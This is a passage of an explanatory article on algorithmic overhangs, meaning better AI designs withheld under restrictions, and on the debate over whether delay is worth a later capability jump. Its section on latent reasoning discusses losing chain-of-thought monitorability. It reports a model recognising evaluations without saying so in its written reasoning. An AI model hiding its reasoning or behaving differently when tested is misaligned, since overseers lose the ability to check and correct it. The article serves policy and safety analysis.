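# Algorithmic Overhang from Withholding Better AI Architectures

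## What an algorithmic overhang is and how a restriction could create one

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better designs or training methods for AI models that developers know about, or could easily find, but do not use. It can build up by accident or because of a rule. A government, a treaty or a pact between companies might permit only approved kinds of model, such as those whose reasoning people can read, and so keep more capable designs out of use. If the rule later lapses or someone breaks it, developers could quickly adopt the unused designs, and AI capabilities could jump.

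Critics of such rules consider that jump a serious drawback because AI progress, which would otherwise be fairly steady, slows and then speeds up suddenly. Defenders answer that the delay gives time for safety research, and that the benefit of this research outweighs the harm from the jump. Much of the literature on this dispute is about unused computer chips, and several of its arguments change when applied to unused ideas.

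### The basic terms

An AI model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the way information passes between them. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017 and that developers keep altering. The research institute Epoch AI found such changes when it compared successive models within the same families in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT models adopted sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, and the Llama models adopted grouped-query attention, which saves memory.

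A training method is the way a model learns its behaviour, from data or from trial and reward. An architecture restriction is a rule, agreement or company policy that allows only approved architectures and training methods.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in design or method that give the same capability for less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better training data. A restriction on architectures would leave developers free to improve their data, so gains from better data would not add to the overhang.

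Effective compute puts computation and algorithms on one scale. If C is the computation that goes into training a model and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some baseline, then effective compute is E = C × A. With invented numbers:

- Approved design: 10²⁶ operations × 1 = 10²⁶.
- Withheld design: 10²⁶ operations × 4 = 4 × 10²⁶.

Now suppose the restriction holds for two years, during which the developer builds ten times as much computing power and uses all of it on approved models. Effective compute climbs to 10²⁷ along the way. At release, the moment when the stored improvement comes into use, it goes to 4 × 10²⁷ without a single new chip. That last factor of four is the algorithmic overhang. (Real factors are hard to pin down: the estimates that *The Closing Window* (2026) collects for algorithmic progress run from 3 to 60 times a year.)

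### From spare hardware to unused designs

"Overhang" originally meant spare hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considered what would follow if software, rather than hardware, were the obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Chips would keep improving while researchers looked for the right program. By the time they found it, machines would be far more powerful than a single human-level AI needed, and this "hardware overhang" would let people immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. If hardware were the obstacle instead, the first such AI would use nearly all the computing power its builders could afford, and the supply of new chips would limit what came next.

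*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) calls the same thing "computing overhang", and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives a similar definition. In all of these accounts, the surplus arises because one ingredient of AI advances faster than another, not because anyone forbids anything. The surplus consists of machines for running AI systems, not for training them.

Later writers used the word in arguments about policy. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the worry with a thought experiment in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Hardware improves throughout the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train far larger models than before. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines the size of an overhang more generally, as the amount by which leading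 developers could raise their systems' capabilities at short notice if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly through larger training runs. In this later sense, compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses to train the strongest models it could.

The idea of an overhang included designs from early on, though they often got little attention. The entry *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Nobody had withheld those algorithms, so the example isn't evidence about restrictions, but it shows how much better algorithms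 can speed up work on the same hardware. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause could leave a "compute and/or algorithm overhang".

Writers still use the term inconsistently. The LessWrong post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* applied it to the opposite situation, in which hardware is powerful but algorithms are not yet good enough to use it, and commenters complained that the title would confuse people. Another post, *Taboo compute overhang*, reports that several of its author's friends gave different meanings for "hardware overhang", and recommends that writers define such terms every time or drop them. From here on, "algorithmic overhang" always means that known designs are better than the ones in use.

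A third phrase, "deployment overhang", refers to something different, which You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang* defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions have learned to do with them. For example, a company might own a capable model but use it only to tidy up emails. Lifting an architecture restriction would not narrow this gap, which shrinks as people learn. A long restriction might even shrink it, since users would have more time with the models they already had.

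### Stored chips and stored ideas

Chips are costly, visible and slow to build. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. That growth took years, even though manufacturers had an unusual head start. They were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could redirect their factories. A government can, at least in principle, measure a compute overhang by counting chips and data centres. When a limit on computing power ends, only the people who own the chips can take advantage of it.

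A design is information, so an employee can quickly copy or memorize it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that information about architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks", which the company gives as a reason for caution in sharing it even with outside evaluators. Designs also cost almost nothing to store, and inspectors can't count them as they can count chips. Once released, a stored design can spread much more widely than stored chips, because every developer with enough computing power can try it.

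Developers need more than a published description of a design to build a strong model on it, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several obstacles. Some improvements have pronounced effects only in large training runs, so small experiments may miss them. Engineers must also adapt a new algorithm to existing hardware and fit it into the software and working habits that developers already have. AI Impacts adds that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had gained experience from one of 10²⁷ the year before, though nobody knows how much better.

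The dependence on scale also conflicts with the formula E = C × A, which treats A as the same number whatever the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to language models were scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older algorithms grew with the computation used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the formula for this reason. It offers, as an extreme alternative, a model in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Past that point, further improvements in the algorithms have no effect until training compute increases.

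Developers keep buying chips while an architecture restriction holds, and they use them on approved models, so there need be no compute overhang. But as training runs grow, so does the gain that a withheld scale-dependent design would have provided. In the invented example above, the factor of four might have been a factor of two when the rule began. Small experiments could not measure this change, so regulators and developers would be guessing at the size of the stock of withheld improvements. Forethought treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they come with limits on computing power.

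### Shelved, untested and undiscovered designs

The size of an algorithmic overhang depends on how far developers had got with a design before the restriction stopped them. Arguments about overhang often treat three different cases as one.

A shelved design is one that a developer has used to train a strong model and then put away, knowing which settings work and which fail. This is the only case in which the gain is fully stored. When the restriction ends, the developer needs little more than a new training run, so nearly the whole gain can arrive at once. The stored gain probably shrinks somewhat over time, as staff leave and the old code falls behind newer hardware.

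An untested design exists in published papers and small experiments, but nobody has tried it at the scale of the leading models, so its stored gain is partly speculative. Some untested designs will prove worthless in large runs, and the good ones will need a series of increasingly large trials before anybody trusts an expensive run to them. But because publication gives everyone the same starting point, a release could set off many such trials in parallel.

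An undiscovered design is one that nobody has found because the research stopped. No gain is ready to use when the restriction ends. Researchers can start looking again, but that takes time. Sandberg's post argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten, since experiments take time and each has to wait for the results of the last. But some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* describes the possibility that the field is only one or a few easy-to-find insights away from a much more efficient route to general AI. If so, a short burst of research after the restriction could produce nearly as much gain as releasing designs that had already been found and withheld. The definition of an algorithmic overhang therefore has to include designs within easy reach.

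Which of these a rule produces depends largely on its wording. If developers may train unapproved models but not sell them, they will accumulate shelved designs; AI Impacts notes that a halt to deployment alone still lets companies learn how to build more powerful models. If the rule forbids large training runs of unapproved designs but allows small-scale research, most of the accumulated designs will be untested. Only a ban on the research itself, like the one in Article VIII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, would leave large numbers of designs undiscovered.

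A limit on computing power might also create an overhang indirectly, depending on how much it slows algorithmic research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithms too. If this is right, limiting chips would leave many designs undiscovered. By contrast, the analysis in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. If so, research would continue under a moderate cap, and untested designs would accumulate.

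### Latent reasoning, a better design with a drawback

Developers might refuse a better design because it can be harder to supervise. "Better" here means more capable for a given amount of computation. A current example is latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal numbers instead of in readable text.

Today's leading models mostly reason in writing. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, takes it back in as input, and continues from there. This text is called the chain of thought, and people or other programs can check it for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a new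 opportunity for safety, though imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Monitoring depends largely on architecture, because standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without the written chain, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

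Latent reasoning removes that need. Normally, a transformer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, at each step and then reduces it to one token, a word or piece of a word. The next step starts from the text so far. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes a version nicknamed "neuralese", which feeds the whole vector back into the model's first layer instead of the token. Another version passes an intermediate result through the same layers several times before the model produces any token.

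One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) identifies the information lost by using tokens as an incentive to switch to vectors. The larger capacity doesn't imply an equally large gain in capability, because a model might not be able to make good use of all of it.

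A restriction could also be partial. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which builds on work at Google DeepMind, offers a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down. A restriction could cap this measure and leave the rest of the architecture free.

The case for holding latent reasoning back depends on what would replace the written chain as a means of supervision. The Frontier Model Forum thinks losing the chain should count as a significant drawback until interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean, can provide similar insight. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic tool that translates internal activity into plain English. The company applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, and in 10 of 16 evaluations the tool found signs that the model had recognised a test in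 more than five percent of cases. In most of those evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. The written chain therefore already leaves things out, which weakens the case for protecting it. The result also suggests how people might one day vet a latent design, though the plausibility of the tool's translations doesn't yet prove that they are accurate.

Written reasoning may also become less readable without any new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a written chain, but so does ordinary progress in predicting text. Its researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale up. Some of this loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that an extra stage of training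 made the written reasoning more informative in all three degraded models they tried. On this evidence, a restriction on latent reasoning would preserve useful but partial readability, perhaps for a limited time.

Latent reasoning seems to have become a different kind of withheld design during 2026. Published methods were mostly untested at the largest scale. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) considered them promising but found that the field lacked mature, widely accepted evaluations, and in June *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* still called it an open question whether the leading models would make the shift. In early September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, calls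 the technique "recurrent depth", the looping version of latent reasoning. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Hashim quotes, thought that the news, if accurate, might be the "single worst development" so far for AI safety and security.

If the reports are accurate, a restriction adopted now would leave companies with unequal stocks of unused designs. OpenAI would have a shelved design, while its rivals would have an untested one and the valuable knowledge that such a design can work.

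### When AI systems propose the designs

So far people have done the inventing, with increasing help from machines. Second Thoughts judges that AI is starting to accelerate its own development in 2026. People worry about a further stage in which AI systems do most of the research, including designing their own successors, and a rule requires human approval before anyone uses a new design.

Approval is slow because reviewers would have to train a test model on the proposed design, check how much of its reasoning they could follow, and repeat the process at larger scales, since a small model may not show the design's strengths and dangers. Suppose AI systems propose 20 promising designs a month and reviewers can clear two. After a year, 216 designs would be waiting. Many would be duds or near-duplicates, and their gains would not simply multiply together, so the backlog would offer far less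 improvement than its length suggests. It would still be an algorithmic overhang, and it would grow because review is slow, even though the rule was never meant to ban anything.

Most of that backlog would be untested, because large trials need computing power that the AI systems cannot create. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even if automated research greatly improves algorithms, capabilities will not advance arbitrarily far until developers have accumulated the compute to exploit the improvement. This limit would make the jump at release smaller. The reduction would be much less if the rule let AI systems test unapproved designs at full scale inside the company, because the backlog would then consist of designs ready for use.

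Having AI systems do the reviews would shorten the queue. But it is unclear whether such systems can be trusted, and they would be evaluating successors whose reasoning people might no longer be able to read.

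## The case that withholding stores up a dangerous jump

A backlog of better designs does no harm while nobody uses it, but critics of restrictions worry about what will happen when developers start using it. They think a restriction only postpones the danger from those designs, which then arrives all at once.

Writers usually make this argument in a few sentences, and mostly about computer chips. Applied to architectures, it needs five premises:

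1. Researchers keep finding better designs while the restriction is in force. If the approved architecture is already close to the best possible, little accumulates and the restriction costs little.
2. The restriction prevents the use of these designs but not their accumulation. A ban strict enough to end the research would leave few designs in stock. So would a ban so weak that developers ignored it, because the gains would then arrive one by one, though perhaps in secret.
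3. The restriction ends abruptly. If regulators approve the stored designs one at a time, capability climbs in smaller steps. If the restriction never ends, people lose the benefits of the designs for good, but there is no jump.
4. Capability then rises quickly. If developers need years to adapt the designs and test them at scale, safety researchers have a chance to keep up.
5. A quick rise is more dangerous than a steady one to the same level. If it isn't, the restriction costs only the benefits people missed while waiting, and whatever safety researchers learned in the meantime is a gain.

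The premises are not independent, because accumulation makes an abrupt end more likely. The longer a restriction lasts, the more designs accumulate, and the more anyone could gain by breaking it. But even if all five premises hold, they establish only that a restriction has a drawback, which the benefit of the delay may still outweigh.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom comes close to stating the whole argument in a paper that lists overhang among fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In his scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, the overhang leads to "explosive advances" that are "riskier than if AI had advanced at a steadier pace throughout". People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker AI systems and adapt to them. Bostrom gives no probability for this scenario, though he calls the ways a pause could backfire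 "many and quite plausible".

Several other items on the list bear on the five premises. Developers might carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries, and parties to an international agreement might cheat. In either case, less scrupulous people would keep producing better designs. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, which would rule out the jump. Much of the rest is about politics: regulation that adds paperwork without reducing risk, a more powerful state, or discredit for people who warned of a catastrophe that didn't come.

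Bostrom sees most value in a brief pause late in development, and he finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. The leader's pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months, so if a company withheld a design it had already tested, the overhang would probably stay small.

### The chip version

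Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarizes a debate that year over whether to pause AI development, among forecasters and activists who all considered AI dangerous. It explains the overhang objection to a simple six-month pause. The pause might slow progress in algorithms very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but it wouldn't slow hardware. When it ended, companies would rush to build models using six months of hardware improvements. AI would reach the level it would have reached without the pause, but in one jump, without the chance to find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

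This version assumes complete catch-up, so the pause gains only six months to prepare. Alexander counts that time as a real benefit. He also thinks short, carefully tailored pauses could improve the odds considerably, so his summary is not a general case against pausing.

Nora Belrose made a general case in the debate that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. It would confine safety researchers to older models, push capabilities research underground or abroad, and increase the chance of a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems quickly become far more powerful. Her figures for the overhang come from hardware. The computing speed a given sum can buy had doubled about every two and a half years, so it would be at least sixteen times greater after a ten-year pause, and developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended.

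Belrose distinguished the pause that advocates would ideally choose from the one that governments would probably adopt, which she expected to leave out some countries and not to restrict hardware research. *Pause For Thought* quotes her prediction that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely from home, and that enforcement would get harder as hardware became cheaper. As the other countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would mount, making a gradual exit difficult. Her argument gives a reason to expect an abrupt end, whereas Bostrom only supposes that the pause is "eventually lifted". One commenter accepted much of her outline but thought that a rapid rise in training compute would be less likely, smaller and less harmful than she predicted.

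A similar account can also support a milder conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host Rob Wiblin discusses the six-month pause proposed in 2023. He thinks that computing power would have kept advancing during the pause, that companies could still have run many kinds of experiment, and that AI would have ended up roughly as capable as it is now. This is close to Alexander's scenario of full catch-up. Yet Wiblin does not call the pause dangerous. He concludes that it would have been almost useless, because the models of 2023 were too weak to pose a direct threat or to help with safety research. He is judging a pause that never happened, but his argument shows that the harm depends on how capable AI systems are before and after the jump.

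### Why speed itself could do harm

Wiblin's guest was Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Ord gives the most detailed account here of how fast progress does damage, although he is talking about AI systems that help build their successors, not about the end of a restriction. Ord says the danger comes from what people don't have time to do, and that speed itself is "not quite the risk".

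Failures are easier to notice and correct when AI capability rises in small steps. Belrose describes safety work as a cycle in which developers observe how a model behaves, choose a correction and try again. With gradual progress, they can also use well-tested models from the previous generation to help check the new one. After a large jump, there is less time for this cycle, and the older models may be too weak to recognise what has gone wrong. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals comes from such jumps, and that even moderately sudden progress is significantly riskier than smooth progress.

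Ord also argues that if AI speeds up research on capabilities more than research on safety and governance, society will reach each new level of capability less prepared than it would have been. This argument applies only partly to a restriction, because a restriction gives safety researchers extra time before the jump, while AI-accelerated research does not. They might reach the same level of capability with better general methods but less experience of the particular design. Much of the dispute with the defenders of delay is about which of these matters more.

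A jump also deprives people of experience with intermediate systems. Ord compares AI with guns, which developed from muskets to machine guns, and with cars, which were slow and few at first. People are bad at predicting the effects of a new technology, he says, but they can learn from harm on a smaller scale. A sudden advance might skip the one system that would have caused serious but manageable damage for people to learn from.

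An architecture restriction would remove less experience of gradual progress than a complete halt of the same length, because approved models would still improve as computing power grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power for training triples every year and better designs double its effect every year, so effective compute normally grows sixfold a year. If a restriction blocks all new designs for three years, approved models still gain a factor of 27 from the additional computing power. Releasing the stored designs then adds a factor of eight, which brings the total to 216, the same as without the restriction. That last factor of eight would normally have taken about 14 months, so the restriction would compress about 14 months of progress into the jump, compared with three years for a complete halt followed by complete catch-up.

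This comparison understates one risk of the restriction. On the steady path, a new architecture first appears in weak models and grows more capable along with everything else. After a three-year restriction, it might first be used at large scale in the most powerful models ever built. Developers would then have no experience with models that use the architecture, even though they would have plenty with other models nearly as powerful.

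Governments need intermediate systems too. Ord expects political leaders to take the danger seriously once they can see it in existing AI systems rather than having to extrapolate. He compares this with the early weeks of the COVID pandemic, when following the case numbers put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. But if AI went from impressive to uncontrollable in one step, leaders would see little evidence of the danger in time. A country with an architecture restriction would at least already have a regulator, but its staff, experienced with the approved designs, might have to write rules for unfamiliar ones just as developers were racing to adopt them.

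Ending a restriction could also let several developers start at once. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, but he accepts that it could backfire by leaving many actors crowded just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. Normally developers are spread out, so the leader meets new problems first and the others can learn from its mistakes. If a dozen companies get permission on the same day, each has reason to fear that a rival will move first, so it may cut testing to save time.

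Ord also describes an opposite danger, in which one developer pulls far ahead. When progress is steady, a laboratory that is one year behind stays one year behind. If the leader makes five years of progress in one, the gap grows much larger, and so does the risk that power ends up in very few hands. The danger an architecture restriction would create depends on who holds the designs. A method that everybody knows from published papers would lead to many developers advancing together. If one company had already trained a strong model on a withheld design, it could leap ahead while its rivals were still running trials.

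Critics generally compare the jump with steady progress, which Belrose argues is the default, but progress may not stay gradual. Ord thinks an explosion in capabilities from self-improving AI is unlikely but credible, and he mentions a rough estimate by his colleague Tom Davidson that five years of progress could happen in one. If progress is going to be that uneven anyway, a restriction does less additional harm by making it uneven. But withheld progress released during such a period could arrive especially fast, because AI systems could work through the backlog. Even one commenter who generally doubts the importance of overhangs makes an exception for a pause that begins shortly before AI can do all of AI research.

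The harm also depends on where progress levels off. Ord points out that if the last five years of AI progress had happened in one year, it would have been very disruptive, but the resulting technology would still have been fairly manageable. A jump of the same size from a higher starting point might produce technology that is much harder to manage.

### From chips to designs

The jump Alexander describes, Belrose's sixteenfold figure and Matthew Barnett's warning that an indefinite pause might collapse all depend on chips. Bostrom also names algorithms. Belrose's realistic pause holds back software while hardware keeps improving and goes unused. An architecture restriction need not leave any chips idle, so her figure does not measure the size of an algorithmic overhang.

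Her argument still has the same structure here, but its premise about accumulation is weaker. As Belrose noted, graphics chips have many uses outside AI, so manufacturers will keep improving them whatever happens to AI companies. A forbidden architecture has no such second market, so a company that can't sell models built on it has less reason to pay for the research, unless it expects the rule to end soon or can use the design internally.

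*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, gives a reason to think the research would continue regardless. It reports an informal conversation with a contributor to the group Anima Labs who goes by antra. According to antra, research on architectures and training needs fairly little money or computing power, and the only reason few people outside the leading laboratories attempt it is that they expect those laboratories to get there first. Antra expects that regulation would make the same research valuable on grey and black markets and scatter it, and doubts that any regulation of AI training could last more than three or four years before somebody defected.

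These are one person's opinions, not backed by data, though the estimate that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow algorithmic research is consistent with them. But a covert group with little computing power could find a promising architecture and test it in small models, and would still struggle to show that it works at the scale of the leading ones. Scattered research would therefore mainly add designs that are untested at scale, which take longer to turn into strong models after a release.

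The harm that a jump would do strengthens the argument. After a chip overhang, developers would build larger versions of a familiar kind of model, and many existing safety methods might still apply. If a government lifted a restriction on latent reasoning, by contrast, models could become more capable while their written reasoning disappeared. Developers would lose a means of supervision just when they most needed it. Critics take much of their case from Ord's mechanisms, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about this design, and in the same interview he argues for immediately banning AI reasoning that people can't monitor.

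### Dangerous models on ordinary computers

Bostrom also describes a more extreme overhang. A pause might last so long that dangerous models, or even superintelligence, could run on "consumer-grade hardware", which would make them ungovernable because inspectors can't watch every home computer as they can large data centres. The danger would then exist even if nobody lifted the pause.

Alexander applies similar reasoning to a total stop enforced by limiting the size of computers, this time arguing from algorithms. Training methods become more efficient every year, so at some point, perhaps decades from now, somebody could train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. Since E = C × A, a developer needs C = E/A operations to reach a fixed level of effective compute E, and C falls as the efficiency A rises. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency triples every year, the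 lowest of the estimates mentioned earlier. After about ten and a half years, the same model would take only 10²¹ operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish that in about four months. Better hardware would shorten both periods.

This is a particular problem for rules that forbid using new designs but allow research on them, because the research steadily reduces the computing power needed to break the rule. The calculation probably overstates the pace, though. It assumes that improvements help small machines as much as large ones, whereas many past improvements had more effect in larger training runs. Gains that depend on scale would least help someone with a laptop. But that limit applies to training, and running a trained model whose files have leaked takes far less computing power.

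### The reply that such a pause has failed

One reader of Bostrom's paper replied that a pause that ends in an overhang is a failed pause. The reader argued that a successful one would also stop progress in computing power and algorithms and make such work taboo, and that governments would lift it only once there was a consensus on safety.

Defenders who answer in this way reject only the premises that designs accumulate and that the restriction ends abruptly. In effect, they concede that if designs do accumulate and the restriction does collapse, a dangerous jump may follow. They also commit themselves to a demanding standard, under which a restriction can succeed only if it covers research as well as models, as the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* does. A restriction that controls only which models companies may build or sell deliberately leaves research free, so it fails by this standard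 from the outset.

Calling the bad outcome a failure doesn't make it less likely, either. Belrose's objection was that governments would adopt a flawed version, and a government choosing a policy has to consider how it might fail. The same reader makes a better point about other items on Bostrom's list, that going ahead isn't necessarily safer just because a pause might fail. Critics therefore need to show that a failed restriction leaves people worse off than no restriction. The reader adds that people can go on adapting to today's AI systems during a pause. That answers part of Bostrom's worry about lost experience, but not the part about stronger systems that nobody has built yet.

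Ord defends a moratorium in more qualified terms. He suggests that if it lasts, it could come to seem normal and grow easier to maintain as it discourages speculative investment. Fewer new architectures would then be stockpiled, because investors have little reason to fund work on a design they expect to stay illegal. To limit accumulated computing power, Ord thinks governments could go further and restrict the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Governments have no comparable point of control over designs, which researchers can develop and test in small models on ordinary hardware.

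## The case that delay is worth the later jump

Defenders of delay argue that even after the jump, AI would be no more capable than it would have been without the restriction. Developers would otherwise have used the better designs as soon as they had them. The restriction keeps AI less capable until it ends, and if developers then catch up completely, AI only reaches the level it would have reached by that date anyway.

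Even if the restriction collapsed, an overhang would do harm only if the danger depended on something besides how capable AI is at a given moment, such as the speed of the change, the experience people lose, or who ends up with the strongest models. People would still miss out on benefits during the delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

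### How much time a restriction gains

This comparison also counts partly against the defenders' case, because the restriction does not delay every level of capability if developers catch up completely. Consider again the invented example of a three-year restriction, in which computing power for training triples every year and better designs would double its effect every year. Effective compute starts at 1. Suppose that developers adopt all the stored designs at once when the restriction ends, and that AI becomes dangerous at some level of effective compute that nobody knows in advance.

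| Dangerous level | Reached without a restriction | Reached with a three-year restriction | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 months | 33 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 31 months | 36 months | 5 months |
| 300 | 38 months | 38 months | none |

If the dangerous level is 20, approved models reach it while the restriction is still in force. People gain about 13 months, and the first dangerous models arrive gradually and in a familiar form. If the level is 100, AI passes it when the withheld architecture is released, five months later than it would have without the restriction but with little warning.

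If the level is 300, the restriction gains no time. Safety researchers have 38 months either way, but under the restriction they spend most of that time with weaker models. They have two months, instead of 16, with models above a level of 27. In this case the critics are right, except that the weaker models probably do less damage.

The case for a restriction is weakest if developers catch up instantly and completely. If they recover only part of the lost ground, the restriction delays even a level of 300.

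The baseline argument also doesn't account for who has the strongest models. If a restriction holds back cautious developers while reckless ones carry on, the danger grows even if nobody's models are stronger than they would have been without the restriction.

### Harmful, or only less useful

The LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) separates two claims that people often conflate: that an overhang makes a pause do more harm than good, and that it makes a pause do less good than a naive estimate suggests. Suppose a pause gives safety researchers the equivalent of ten extra months of work, and the jump afterwards takes away four. The pause is still worth having because it leaves them with a net gain of six months.

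Much of what critics say supports only the weaker claim. Alexander, for example, raises the overhang objection but still counts the six months of preparation as a real gain. According to the post, people should be slow to accept the stronger claim, because it implies that a side effect of a pause is larger than the main effect. That can happen, but anyone who claims it has to show it for the particular policy.

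This presumption is weaker than it looks, because in the example above the main effect is zero if AI becomes dangerous only at a level of 300, and even a small side effect would then outweigh it. A related concession in the post is that a pause clearly buys time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended, so the less likely someone thinks that is, the less they should expect from the pause.

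The post has a better argument about how long the jump would take. It compares capability rising by one point at each of ten steps with no progress for nine steps and a ten-point rise in the last. Someone who thinks researchers learn far more from stronger models has reason to prefer the steady path. But many people who think so also expect AI to advance quickly near the end, leaving only a year or two with very strong models even without restrictions. If developers take that long to use up the overhang, researchers lose none of this time. The loss is large only if developers finish within months, or perhaps a year, which the post describes as unlikely.

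For architectures, this depends on which designs developers already have. The post's argument applies well to untested designs, but a company with a shelved design might need only months.

### Total time and time with strong models

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Cruxes for overhang*, responded to Belrose in a comment on her essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. He understood her to mean that safety depends more on how long researchers have with very capable systems than on how long they have before such systems appear. He gave more weight to the total time, and said he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay.

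He attributed the difference to two beliefs. First, he was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will doubt that a year or two with the strongest models would be enough, and will want researchers to start early. Second, he was more optimistic that current research would help to align powerful AI later. If lessons from today's models carry over, a month of work now is worth nearly as much as a month at the end.

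The conflict is smaller if a restriction still allows fairly strong models. Stein-Perlman supposed that powerful AI would arrive in 2030 with a training run of 10³⁰ operations. He agreed with Belrose that a cap of 10²³ operations, well below what GPT-4 used, would be a mistake. But he thought a cap of 10²⁸ would delay powerful AI without most of the drawbacks she feared. Researchers working under a high cap have strong models to study, so the delay gives them more of the kind of time Belrose values.

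An architecture restriction works somewhat like a rising cap, because approved models continue to improve with more computing power. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that some pauses could last until powerful AI arrived by a permitted route, in which case the overhang would no longer matter. In the example above, this happens when the dangerous level is 20, because the first dangerous systems would use the approved architecture and appear while the restriction was still in force.

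### The record of early alignment research

Belrose argues from history that early time for alignment research is worth little. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, debated philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and she expects a pause to bring a similar period of stagnation.

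Several commenters disputed Belrose's account. She had written that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading group in that period, admitted its efforts had failed. One commenter replied that the institute had partly wound down one research programme while continuing others, and that posts by one of its researchers had helped his own thinking. Another pointed out that very few people worked on alignment then, which would explain much of the slow progress. One commenter who sided with Belrose said he would take a year of current progress over ten years of pre-2018 research.

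In a further reply, a commenter accepts that early research was less useful but asks whether the cause still applies. The commenter says researchers lacked direction because they didn't know what kind of system powerful AI would be. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and researchers had already turned from theory to experiments. It would be surprising if none of what they learned carried over.

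That seems right, and Belrose partly conceded it. She wrote that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, but that research would get considerably worse without regular contact with new capabilities. How much worse depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experimental work. A restriction imposed in 2026 would leave researchers with much stronger models than GPT-4, so the years before 2020 are a poor guide to what they would achieve.

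The record also doesn't cover work outside the laboratory. Another commenter expected alignment research to suffer in a pause but noted that capabilities would stand still too, which would give governments time to work out standards and regulations. Officials don't need a stronger model to do that work, though, as Ord argues, they may need one to feel any urgency.

### Why another year might be worth more now

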